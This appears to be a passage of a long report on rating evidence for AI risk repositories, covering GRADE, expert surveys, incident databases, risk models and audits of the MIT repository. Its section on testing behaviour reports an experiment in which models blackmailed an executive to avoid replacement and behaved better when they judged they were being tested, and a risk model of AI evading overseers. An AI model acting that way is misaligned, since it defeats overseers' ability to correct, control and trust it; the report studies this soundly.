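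The "without label" column affects how useful the mitigation looks. Guyatt, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 6* that reviewers take the relative effect from the studies and apply it to a realistic starting level for the people they care about. Here the relative effect is 15.1 ÷ 17.9, or about 0.84. If 40% of a platform's users believed a false claim, the same relative effect would lower that to about 34%, a drop of 6 points instead of 3. A maintainer would need other data from the platform to estimate that starting level, because it can't be taken from the experiments.

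A table can list up to seven outcomes, which reviewers are supposed to choose before they see the results. For labels, the table should include belief in true claims and in unlabelled false claims. Otherwise readers would see the benefit but not the side effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the same concern about true information and about labelling only some of the AI content on a platform.

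### When nobody has studied the effect

If a maintainer searches for studies of whether legal protection for whistleblowers reduces harm from AI and finds none, the certainty column should read "no studies found". A rating of "very low" means that studies exist but reviewers have little confidence in them. This distinction helps research funders see whether a question needs a first study or a better one than those already done.

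Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to keep an important outcome in the table even if there are no data on it. Deleting the row would hide the gap. An outcome with no events needs a different mark from one with no studies, because finding no events still gives information about the risk. In the review of flight stockings, nine studies followed 2,821 travellers and none of them died, so by the rule of three the risk of death was probably below about one in 940.

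Maintainers should also avoid reporting no evidence when indirect evidence exists. Guyatt and colleagues complain that guideline writers sometimes report no evidence for children when there are good trials in adults. Studies of whistleblowers in finance or aviation might similarly provide indirect evidence about AI companies. Maintainers could write "no direct studies found" in an entry and rate the indirect evidence separately, probably as low or very low.

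### How well raters agree

Cochrane's guidance is that two people should ideally rate the evidence independently and then reach a consensus. In a 2013 study, Mustafa and colleagues tested how closely independent raters agree by having 25 trained people rate the evidence for 16 health outcomes. When the raters relied on their general impression, the reliability of their ratings was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. When they used GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among students and 0.72 among members of the GRADE working group. However, some of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE, and people without training would probably agree less.

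Raters seem to agree less on some of the judgements that go into a rating than on the final grade. Guyatt and colleagues cite studies that found low agreement between people using RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing bias in randomised trials. Review teams have also often misunderstood the questions in ROBINS-I. The raters in Mustafa's study may have reached similar final grades partly because there are only four to choose from.

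Two sensible people could rate the evidence on labels differently. One who treated images and text as separate questions might not rate down for inconsistency, and would then rate the evidence from images as moderate. Another might rate down two levels for indirectness because no experiment took place on a real platform, and end at very low. Maintainers should therefore publish both raters' original judgements on each of the five problems as well as the agreed rating. AI mitigations are less familiar than drugs, so early disagreements would show where the instructions need more detail.

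### Criticisms of GRADE

Critics often object that GRADE still depends on judgement. Reviewers have to choose how many flaws make a study high-risk, and published reviews have used thresholds of one, two and three. Guyatt and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often such flaws distort results, and they doubt that anyone ever will. They ask reviewers to state which threshold they chose and why. Schünemann and colleagues also accept that a rating is a judgement, but argue that GRADE makes the judgement transparent. This is a fair defence if reviewers publish their reasons. A repository that shows only the word "low" appears to follow a method, but its readers can't see the reasons for the rating.

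*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter responding to the *BMJ* series, argues that GRADE often lends credibility to flawed clinical studies. Core GRADE's rules on risk of bias should prevent this, since they normally lower the certainty rating by one level when flawed trials dominate a review. But the rules work only if someone has examined the trials properly. The danger is probably greater for AI repositories, where a maintainer could copy a paper's abstract into a table and attach a grade within minutes.

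GRADE had also become hard to use. In *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that two decades of separate papers had left users with guidance that was poorly organised and partly out of date. Their simplified version, Core GRADE, reduces the choice of thresholds to two and sorts studies into low and high risk of bias. Maintainers without medical training would do better to start with Core GRADE than with the older papers.

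The most important criticism of GRADE for AI concerns its starting levels. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that other researchers have questioned whether randomised trials should automatically rank above other studies. GRADE's developers can point to the rules for rating up, the option of starting every study at high with ROBINS-I, and the exception for harms that only the intervention can cause. Even so, researchers can randomise labels much more easily than laws, audits or company policies. Most evidence on the latter three will start at low, and unless the effects are very large, a well-designed comparison of countries may end up only one level above a careless one. Users will need the reasons for each rating to tell such studies apart.

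## Rating claims about rare or future harms

Many entries in risk repositories describe harms that have never occurred. Researchers can run randomised experiments on labels for false posts, but not on a catastrophe. To rate these entries, maintainers have to use incident reports, tests of AI systems, expert surveys, quantitative models and theoretical arguments, which support different kinds of claim. Among the MIT subdomains, AI-enabled fraud already costs people money, while the harm people fear most from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals, lies in the future.

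### Counting incidents

One confirmed case in which a criminal used a cloned voice to get money out of someone proves that such fraud is possible. A thousand more cases would add nothing on that point. They might show how common the fraud is, but only to someone who knows how the reports came about:

reports = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

If reports double while use triples, and people report the same share of harms, harms per use have fallen by a third (2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67). The total number of harms has still doubled, and a regulator may care more about that than the rate. But the share of harms reported rarely stays the same. In this example, harms per use have fallen by two thirds if press interest doubles the share reported, but risen by a third if companies become more secretive and the share halves.

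Companies have reasons not to report incidents. In summer 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. It also argues that New York's new AI safety law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that developers can't easily observe what happens to models that anyone can download. A lack of entries in an incident database is therefore poor evidence of safety, especially for misalignment, where the developer may be the only one to see an incident.

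Trends in the share of incidents need similar care. MIT's incident timeline shows that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share involving unreliable systems fell over the same period, and a fall in one category's share raises the combined share of the rest. If a database has 20 frauds among 100 incidents one year and 20 among 80 the next, the share of fraud rises from 20% to 25% although the number of frauds hasn't changed. MIT's fraud category also includes plagiarism and humiliating or sexual images. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, so some of the rise may come from sexual deepfakes rather than from what most readers would call fraud.

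### Deciding whether AI was the cause

An incident supports a claim about AI only if AI contributed to the harm, and databases often include cases where this is unclear. The OECD monitor classed a worldwide outage as an AI incident although the company denied that AI had caused it. The AI-generated explanation for this classification was that the AI system was "affected and part of the impacted services", which suggests that the outage disrupted the AI system rather than being caused by it.

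In another case, lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell reportedly used generative AI to draft a brief with nearly 30 defective or invented citations. According to the AI Incident Database, the judge fined two of them $3,000 each, citing either improper use of AI or gross carelessness. A court can punish the errors without deciding between the two, but anyone counting harms from AI needs to know whether AI caused them. The evidence of AI involvement is even weaker for a 2025 report by the consultancy KPMG. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. According to the AI Incident Database, the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

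Maintainers could record AI involvement as confirmed, alleged, disputed or unknown, and let users filter out the doubtful cases. They would still have to ask what would have happened without AI. Voice-cloning scams require AI, so case reports are enough to show that this kind of fraud exists. But the same criminal might otherwise have sent an ordinary email and taken the same amount. Showing that AI has increased total fraud losses therefore requires an estimate of what losses would have been without it, which incident reports don't provide.

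### Testing what AI systems can do

Tests can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. One such demonstration is enough to show that the attack is feasible, but not how many people will try it or how much damage they will do. The OECD monitor sensibly classifies an AI pilot that beat human pilots in simulated combat as a hazard, not an incident.

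Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret than tests of capability. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. Some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. This is good evidence that models can act against the people they work for. However, the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may therefore look safer than it is. Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

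Finding no sabotage in tests is weaker evidence than finding some, partly because tests can miss rare events. If 1,000 test runs contain no sabotage, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At a million runs a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, which is the assumption most in doubt.

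### What 272 experts expect

For most future harms, the only numbers available are experts' estimates. The MIT group relies mainly on its Delphi survey, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, saw the others' answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that the experts came from 37 countries and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts estimated harm only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

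For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the survey's charts, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

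The researchers then averaged the levels, weighted by probability. An example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* has probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%:

mean severity = (1 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.30) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.15) + (5 × 0.05) = 2.55

The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity, followed by misalignment. Under "business as usual", nobody adds mitigations specific to AI.

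| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

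Experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than they gave false information, but misalignment is not among the top five risks by average severity score. Averaging treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people therefore scores 3, the same as a risk with an equal chance of harming nobody or killing more than a million. For rare disasters, the probability of the worst level is a much better guide than the average score.

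Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how correlated the risks are. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

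The surveyed experts judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to fraud. The order of priorities depended partly on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts, regardless of specialism, picked their three greatest concerns.

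### How far to trust the survey

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, and several facts suggest that these beliefs are too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may have entered the field because the risks worried them. Some had nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Earlier research found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The estimates agree with those from forecasting platforms only "within an order of magnitude", so estimates of 2% and 17% would count as agreeing.

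Averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed, and they disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. A mean of 17% could come from a panel that agreed on 17%, or from one split evenly between 2% and 32%. The written comments on misalignment suggest the panel was closer to split. Some experts thought AI systems had no goals of their own, while others thought a catastrophe was unlikely but would happen quickly if it came.

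Experts may also have interpreted "catastrophic" differently. One who commented on discrimination wrote about keeping its cost below $20 billion a year, which over five years adds up to exactly the $100 billion threshold. If losses are added up this way, millions of ordinary frauds could amount to a catastrophe without any single disastrous event. With mitigations, the estimate for fraud is between 5% and 10%, because only five other risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The estimate for misalignment is about the same, though the two would probably reach the threshold in very different ways.

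A repository can cite the survey as good evidence of what a large group of AI risk specialists believed in late 2025, but only as weak evidence for the probabilities themselves. Surveying more specialists of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without making the estimates more accurate.

### Building a model of the risk

A quantitative risk model breaks a harm into steps and estimates each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of how failures of individual parts in nuclear reactors could combine into an accident. It also describes FAIR, a cybersecurity method that estimates how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much each success costs.

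Fraud suits this method well. Suppose criminals make 10 million AI-assisted attempts a year, one in 1,000 succeeds and the average loss is $2,000:

10,000,000 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $20 million

If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the total could be off by a factor of 27 when all three are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a factor of about seven is more realistic, which gives a range of roughly $3 million to $134 million. Banks and police could narrow this wide range by measuring any of the three inputs.

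A model of misalignment might multiply the chance that a system acquires a harmful goal, the chance that it then evades its overseers and the chance that it then causes mass harm. At 10% each, the result is 0.1%. But a system able to hide a harmful goal is probably also good at evading its overseers. If the last two chances are each 50% once the system has a harmful goal, the result is 2.5%, 25 times higher. Jackson and colleagues explain that Bayesian networks can represent how each step depends on earlier ones. For misalignment, the numbers in such a network come mostly from experts, so the model may only rearrange the opinions that a survey would collect.

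Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but developers of general-purpose AI can't do this for their systems, because these work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the most advanced developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. For now, researchers can use risk models mainly to find which assumption matters most and so decide what to test next.

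### Arguing from theory

A theoretical argument can identify a danger that no database has recorded. Concern about misalignment began with such an argument. Developers train a system to score well on something they can measure, the measure differs from what they want, and a capable system may learn to pursue the measure. The argument shows how the harm could arise and what to look for, but not how probable it is. Each added premise is also one more that could be false.

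Some arguments concern changes too slow to appear as incidents. Saeri and colleagues cite one by Kulveit and colleagues, who reason that ordinary people have power partly because economies and states need their labour and consent. If AI removes the need for both, strikes and votes may lose their force. Researchers can't test this by experiment, but they can watch for early signs, such as governments depending less on taxes on wages. An argument with observable signs like these deserves more weight than one that fits any outcome.

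Maintainers should record an argument's main premises in the entry and link evidence to each one separately. Later tests can then strengthen or weaken part of the argument, even if the harm never occurs.

### GRADE, the IPCC and IARC

Reviewers can use three established systems to rate such a mixture of evidence. Under GRADE's 2021 guidance on modelled evidence, they judge how certain the inputs are and how credible the model is, then apply the usual reasons for rating down to its output. The output of a model built on experts' guesses would normally be rated as low or very low certainty, however sophisticated the mathematics.

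The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. It expresses likelihood on a different scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The agreement rating would suit AI, where specialists can read the same studies and reach opposite conclusions, but the rating needs the same checks for independence as a count of frameworks.

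The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) rates three streams of evidence separately: cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals and the mechanism by which a substance might cause it. It then combines the ratings by published rules. For example, limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals usually lead to a rating of "probably carcinogenic". For AI, the streams could be harm in real use, behaviour in tests and a mechanism that explains both. IARC's categories reflect the strength of the evidence that a hazard exists, not the size of the hazard. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in the top category, though smoking kills far more people.

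The table suggests how each system might rate claims about the two risks. Other raters could reasonably differ by a level.

| Claim | GRADE | IPCC | IARC, adapted to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud harms people today | High certainty | High confidence | Established hazard |
| With mitigations, fraud has a 5% to 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 | Very low certainty | Low confidence | Outside its scope |
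| AI systems in ordinary use sometimes act against their users' aims | Low certainty | Medium confidence | Probable hazard |
| With mitigations, misalignment has a 9% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 | Very low certainty | Very low confidence | Outside its scope |

The three rating systems differ most on the claim about ordinary use. GRADE rates it low because the best evidence comes from artificial tests and the field reports are unreliable. The field reports include online posts like those collected for *Scheming in the wild*, some of which may describe plain malfunctions. The IARC method gives credit for the agreement between tests, field reports and a plausible mechanism. It is probably the fairest of the three for a danger that people can study in the laboratory before it does much damage. However, it can't rate a forecast, so a repository that adopts it for hazards would need GRADE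 or the IPCC scale for probabilities.

Claims about future harm from fraud and from misalignment are also closer in strength of evidence than the reputations of the two risks suggest. Fraud is far better documented than misalignment, but evidence that it happens is of little help in predicting whether losses will reach $100 billion by 2030.

### Certainty, likelihood and severity

A repository needs to record the probability of a harm, its severity, and how certain those two estimates are. Safety standards already separate the first two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability of harm to people and the severity of that harm. The MIT repository records none of the three.

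A single rating of "medium risk" could mean a frequent nuisance, a remote chance of disaster or a guess made without data. With three fields, the misalignment entry might list the severity as more than a million deaths or an equivalent harm, the likelihood as 9% by 2030 with mitigations according to the MIT survey, and the certainty as very low. The likelihood field needs the deadline and the scenario as well as the number, because the same survey gives about 17% without mitigations. It should also allow several estimates, so that if forecasters later put the figure at 1%, readers can see both.

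Severity is the hardest field to fill from past events. The incident tracker from the MIT AI Risk Initiative rates 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and damage to public knowledge, but its "negligible" level covers both trivial harm and no reported harm. Its ratings also describe what has happened so far, and an incident database cannot include the worst outcome until it has happened, which is too late for the record to be useful. The severity of an incident and the potential severity of a risk therefore belong in different fields.

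### Do ratings penalise new catastrophic risks?

A risk that would be catastrophic the first time it happened has no incidents, trials or measured rate. Any system that grades risks by such evidence will rate it near the bottom and put a familiar nuisance with hundreds of reports at the top. People who worry about such catastrophic risks may fear that readers will take a grade of "very low" as permission to ignore them.

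Low certainty does not mean low probability. If the evidence can't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 20% chance, certainty is very low, but someone who considers the two equally plausible should still act as if the chance were about 10%. Low certainty also means that a claim may be exaggerated. If the evidence for a 17% chance of catastrophe is poor, the true chance could be 40% or close to zero.

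It also relies on readers to keep the two ideas separate, and many won't. A civil servant who sorts a spreadsheet by certainty and reads the top 20 rows will never reach misalignment. The IPCC faced a similar problem with the possible collapse of ice sheets, which scientists understand poorly. In its 2021 report, it had low confidence in a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but it still put the figure in the summary for policymakers and said that such a rise could not be ruled out.

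Repositories could keep severe but uncertain risks visible by sorting entries by potential severity unless the user chooses otherwise. They could also write "not estimated" where a likelihood is missing, since software may treat a blank as zero. They could ask for a stated mechanism and at least one observation that would count against the claim, so that an idea doesn't rise to the top just because it is alarming. Governments can decide separately how to respond to a severe risk with very low certainty, but they need to see the entry first.

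## Publishing, correcting and auditing a repository

A likelihood of 9% or a certainty of "very low" is of little use to readers who can't tell who assigned it, when, or whether anyone has changed it since. Maintainers therefore have to publish a record of their work along with the entries. Medical reviewers and data archivists have written several sets of rules for such records, though not for AI risk repositories, and each set covers only part of what an outsider would want to check.

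### What reviewers have to report

Many medical reviewers follow PRISMA, a list of what a published review should contain. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, which has 27 items. Reviewers give the full query for every database and the date they last searched it. They list documents that seemed to qualify but didn't, with the reasons, and explain any departures from their protocol. They also name their funders, declare competing interests and say where readers can find the data.

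Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, add four items for living reviews:

- the schedule for searching and for the later steps, with any plan for ending the updates
- changes to the methods since the previous version
- changes to the results since the previous version
- the authors of each version and what each of them did

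Each version also needs a number. Between versions, authors post a short notice stating whether the review is still active, when they last searched, which new studies have yet to be added and when the next version is due.

The MIT repository does well on the original list, since Slattery and colleagues publish their query, search date, protocol changes, funding, interests and data. It has more gaps on the additions for living reviews. The December 2025 release came 20 months after the team's last reported database search, and a visitor who sees only the release date will probably assume that the search covered 2025.

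A complete report can still describe a poor review. A team that searched only one database meets the PRISMA items on searching if it reports this honestly, and Page and colleagues warn readers not to use the items to judge a review's quality. It is also unclear how best to get authors to follow reporting checklists. Researchers had tested only 11 of 31 proposed methods, mostly in observational studies with a high risk of bias.

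### Identifiers and provenance

Under the FAIR principles, which researchers and publishers proposed in 2016, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. To be findable, each item needs a unique, permanent identifier. The MIT subdomain codes can't serve as these identifiers, because the website and the paper use 4.2 for different subdomains. Codes based on an item's place in a list also tend to change when someone reorders the list. An arbitrary number that maintainers never reuse is safer, and the category can go in a separate column.

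To be reusable, data need a clear licence and a detailed record of where they came from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes its data under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit. According to its repository page, the database links each risk to the source's title and authors, with quotations and page numbers. These details are the most useful part of the record because readers can use them to check an entry without having to trust the team.

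Slattery and colleagues don't list the coder, the coding date or the version of the definitions among the details on their extraction form. Someone who disputes a label can check the quotation but can't tell whether the coder was using an older definition. A fuller record for the 2021 entry on privacy leaks might look like the following example, in which the identifier, names and dates are invented.

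| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Identifier | RISK-00412 |
| Source | Title, authors, exact quotation and page |
| Added | Version 1, August 2024 |
| Label | Compromise of privacy |
| Labelled by | Coder B, 12 June 2024, first edition of the definitions |
| Last change | Version 5, spelling of the title corrected |
| Status | Active |

### Versions and retired entries

The MIT team dates each release and names the documents it added, and the December 2025 announcement describes each new framework in a few sentences. This is good practice, but the release list records only additions. Akl and colleagues also want authors to report anything they have removed, and why.

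The first version of a living review of drugs to prevent covid-19 included a trial that showed large benefits from ivermectin. After the trial was retracted, the reviewers dropped it from the second version and told readers why. If they had just deleted it, a doctor who remembered the trial wouldn't have known whether it had been discredited or left out by mistake.

Repository maintainers can keep retired entries in the file, mark them as retired and leave them out of the totals. Under the FAIR principles, a description of the data should likewise stay available after the data are gone. When maintainers merge two entries, the old identifier should lead to the remaining entry, as it does for the concept that Galdon Clavell and colleagues renamed.

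Maintainers who change a definition should add a similar note and state whether anyone has rechecked the older entries. For medical reviews, Akl and colleagues recommend that authors say whether they have applied a new method to studies already in the review, but they found no published example of anyone doing so.

The MIT website invites users to copy the database from Google Sheets or OneDrive. A user's copy doesn't change when the team updates the original, so the version number and search date should be inside the file as well as on the website. Otherwise, someone who opens a colleague's copy a year later may not know how old it is.

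### Handling corrections

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a public feedback form, and its guidance for AI assistants directs people with "data issues" to the contact and feedback links on its site. It says it reviews submissions "regularly", which is too vague for someone who reports an error to know when to expect an answer. An outsider could test the process by reporting a real mistake, such as the swapped subdomain codes, and timing the correction.

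Maintainers should also publish a list of corrections, with the dates each error was reported and fixed. A long list is usually a good sign, though it may look embarrassing. If only one person codes each of 1,725 entries and the list is empty, the most likely explanation is that few people have checked the entries.

Corrections are more urgent in incident databases, because a wrong entry may accuse a real person of a crime. Keeping the retired entry fully visible would repeat the accusation, so the maintainer can remove the name and details but leave the identifier, the date and a note that the entry was wrong. Researchers can still reconcile the totals, and a search for the person's name no longer finds the entry.

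### Funding, interests and continuity

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the MIT risk repository. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the design, analysis or reporting. They also declare that two authors work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks and could gain if other companies worried more about those risks. Coefficient Giving has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, so a sceptic may suspect that the repository gives them too much space. The disclosure doesn't settle whether it does, but the data are open, so anyone can recode a sample to check.

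The paper has one funding statement for the whole project. In a living review, each version needs its own, because a new funder or author may join between releases.

Maintainers should also record who paid for the documents they include. Page and colleagues give funding sources as an example of what reviewers might collect from each study. The MIT extraction form, as the paper describes it, has no field for funding. The MIT team built its classification of harms from a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their affiliation is no reason to distrust the taxonomy, but a funding field would let readers check whether documents from companies mention the concentration of power less often than other documents do.

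Funding also affects how long a repository lasts. The TRUST principles, which data archivists published in 2020, cover transparency, responsibility, user focus, sustainability and technology. Under sustainability, an archive should have plans for future funding, for recovering from disasters and for keeping its data available if it closes. Akl and colleagues ask teams that write living reviews to describe their plan for ending updates or say that they have none.

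The MIT team has promised to say if the repository becomes a static archive. It has also deposited the data on the Open Science Framework under a permanent identifier, so a copy should survive if the website disappears. The licence allows another group to continue the work. The deposit would be most useful if it held every past release as well as the latest.

### Judging the methods

Two tools help outsiders judge how well reviewers did the work they report. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, published a 16-item tool for appraising reviews of health treatments. Appraisers treat some weaknesses as critical, such as failing to register a protocol or to assess the risk of bias in each study. Having only one person extract the data is a lesser weakness. *The Effectiveness of Preventative Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Problems*, a review that used the tool, explains how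 the rating follows from these judgements:

| Weaknesses | Confidence in the review |
|---|---|
| No critical ones and at most one other | High |
| No critical ones but several others | Moderate |
| One critical | Low |
| More than one critical | Critically low |

The MIT team registered a protocol. It also narrowly met the tool's requirement to search within 24 months of finishing the review, since the March 2026 paper came out 23 months after the search. But the team didn't appraise the documents it included, so the repository could rate no higher than "low". That rating is harsh for a catalogue that makes no claims about the effects of treatments, though it is a fair warning to anyone who cites the repository as evidence that a risk is serious.

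ROBIS, a tool from 2016, is probably a better fit. Assessors look for bias in a review's inclusion criteria, search and selection, data collection and appraisal, and synthesis. They then judge whether its conclusions take these problems into account. For the MIT repository, an assessor would probably raise the criteria added after registration, the unread records and the single coder. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the single coder as a limitation, but an assessor would probably object to their advice that regulators design interventions around the split between human and AI causes. ROBIS relies more on judgement than AMSTAR 2 does, so two assessors should work separately and publish their reasons.

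### Do the totals add up?

An auditor can check a repository by adding up its published numbers. The MIT team left 245 of its 1,725 entries unclassified by cause, but the text of its paper accounts for only 223. The remaining 22 may come under "other reasons", which the paper mentions without giving a number.

Those 22 entries hardly affect the results. Even if humans had caused all 22 risks, the human share would rise only from 38% to just under 39%. Readers can probably settle the question by filtering the spreadsheet for blank causes and reading the notes, if the team recorded a reason for each. A table of reasons with counts adding up to 245 would make that check unnecessary.

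The additions announced with each release show a larger gap. The document counts add up correctly (43 + 13 + 9 + 9 = 74), but the entry counts do not.

| Release | Entries added, as announced | Sum of announced entries | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 770 | 770 | 777 |
| December 2024 and April 2025 | about 900 | 1,670 | 1,612 |
| December 2025 | about 200 | 1,870 | 1,725 |

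Slattery and colleagues give the figure of 777 in the abstract of their first paper. The figure of 1,612 comes from the April 2025 version, and the law firm Burges Salmon gives the same total in its summary of that version, *MIT living AI Risk Repository*.

Rounding could explain the difference in the middle row, since the difference between two numbers rounded to the nearest hundred can be off by as much as 100. It can't explain the last row, where the total rose by only 113, which would round to 100, not 200. If the announcement is right and the team counted in the same way both times, it must have removed or merged between about 40 and 140 older entries. That would be reasonable maintenance, and perhaps an improvement, but the list of releases doesn't mention it, so a user who finds an entry missing can't tell whether the team removed it on purpose.

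### Which version did a later paper use?

An auditor can also look at how other researchers cite the repository. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the risks in reports from 18 US state AI committees with those in the MIT repository. They say they used the March 2025 version, which they describe as having "over 700 risks" from 65 documents.

No release matches that description. The first had 777 entries from 43 documents, and the one with 65 documents had 1,612 entries. The paper almost certainly combines the number of risks in the first release with the number of documents in the later one, although 1,612 is also literally "over 700".

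The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the analysis. The paper gives the share of repository documents that mention each of the seven domains and 24 subdomains. Of these 31 percentages, 29 are identical to those Slattery and colleagues published for the 65-document release. The other two, for competitive dynamics and multi-agent risks, are each two points lower, a difference of about one document. So the most striking contrast still holds, with misalignment appearing in 48% of the repository's documents and in none of the 18 state reports.

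The MIT team's pages may have caused the confusion. The preprint server's listing for the April 2025 version still has the old abstract, which gives 777 risks, 43 documents and 23 subdomains, while the paper gives 1,612 risks, 65 documents and 24 subdomains. Someone who took one number from the listing and the other from the paper would produce this mixture, though there is no proof that this happened.

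The paper's suggested citation wouldn't have helped either, because in the April 2025 version it gives the year as 2024 and has no version number. The version's date is also ambiguous, since the paper counts documents as of March 2025 while the website lists the release under April. Citing "Version 3, 1,612 entries from 65 documents" would remove the doubt.

Version numbers matter even when nobody makes a mistake. Between the release with 65 documents and the one with 74, the share of documents that mention privacy fell from 59% to 56%, and the share that mention cyberattacks and weapons rose from 57% to 60%. Anyone who repeats the comparison with the current spreadsheet will get slightly different results, and will need the version number to know that the data have changed.

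### A checklist for auditors

Auditors can apply the tests below to any repository. Most take a few minutes, but tracing a sample of entries to their sources and waiting for a reply to a correction take the longest. Auditors should decide in advance which failures would rule out their intended use. A missing succession plan, for example, matters far more to a regulator who plans to cite the repository for ten years than to someone who needs a single quotation.

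| Test | Evidence that would satisfy it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader cite one entry? | A permanent identifier that maintainers never reuse | FAIR |
| Can a reader retrieve an old version? | Numbered, dated copies of every release, with the number inside the file | PRISMA-LSR, FAIR |
| When did the team last search? | A date for each source searched, shown beside the release date | PRISMA 2020 |
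| Could someone repeat the selection? | A protocol, full queries, and a list of excluded documents with reasons | PRISMA 2020, AMSTAR 2 |
| Do entries match their sources? | A random sample of 60 entries, each with its quotation on the stated page | FAIR |
| Are the labels reliable? | The coder or model, date and definitions for each label, plus results from a second coder | ROBIS |
| Do the totals add up? | Counts of added, removed, merged and unclassified entries that produce the published total | PRISMA-LSR |
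| What happened to old entries? | Retired and merged entries still on record, with reasons and links | PRISMA-LSR, FAIR |
| Does anyone fix errors? | A dated list of corrections, and a reply to a test report within a stated time | TRUST |
| Who paid, and who could gain? | Funding and interests for each version, and the funder of each source document | PRISMA-LSR, AMSTAR 2 |
| Can other people reuse the data? | An open licence and a file that common software can read | FAIR |
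| What happens when the team stops? | A date or event that triggers an "archived" label, a deposited copy, and a named successor or a statement that there is none | PRISMA-LSR, TRUST |

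## Using graded entries in policy decisions

An auditor can establish that a repository is well kept, but a legislator also needs to know which policy decisions its entries justify. The documented policy uses so far are fairly modest. Experts have cited the MIT repository in an international assessment, and researchers have used its categories to sort laws and compare government reports. None of these cases shows a government adopting a rule because of an entry.

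### How repositories have reached policymakers

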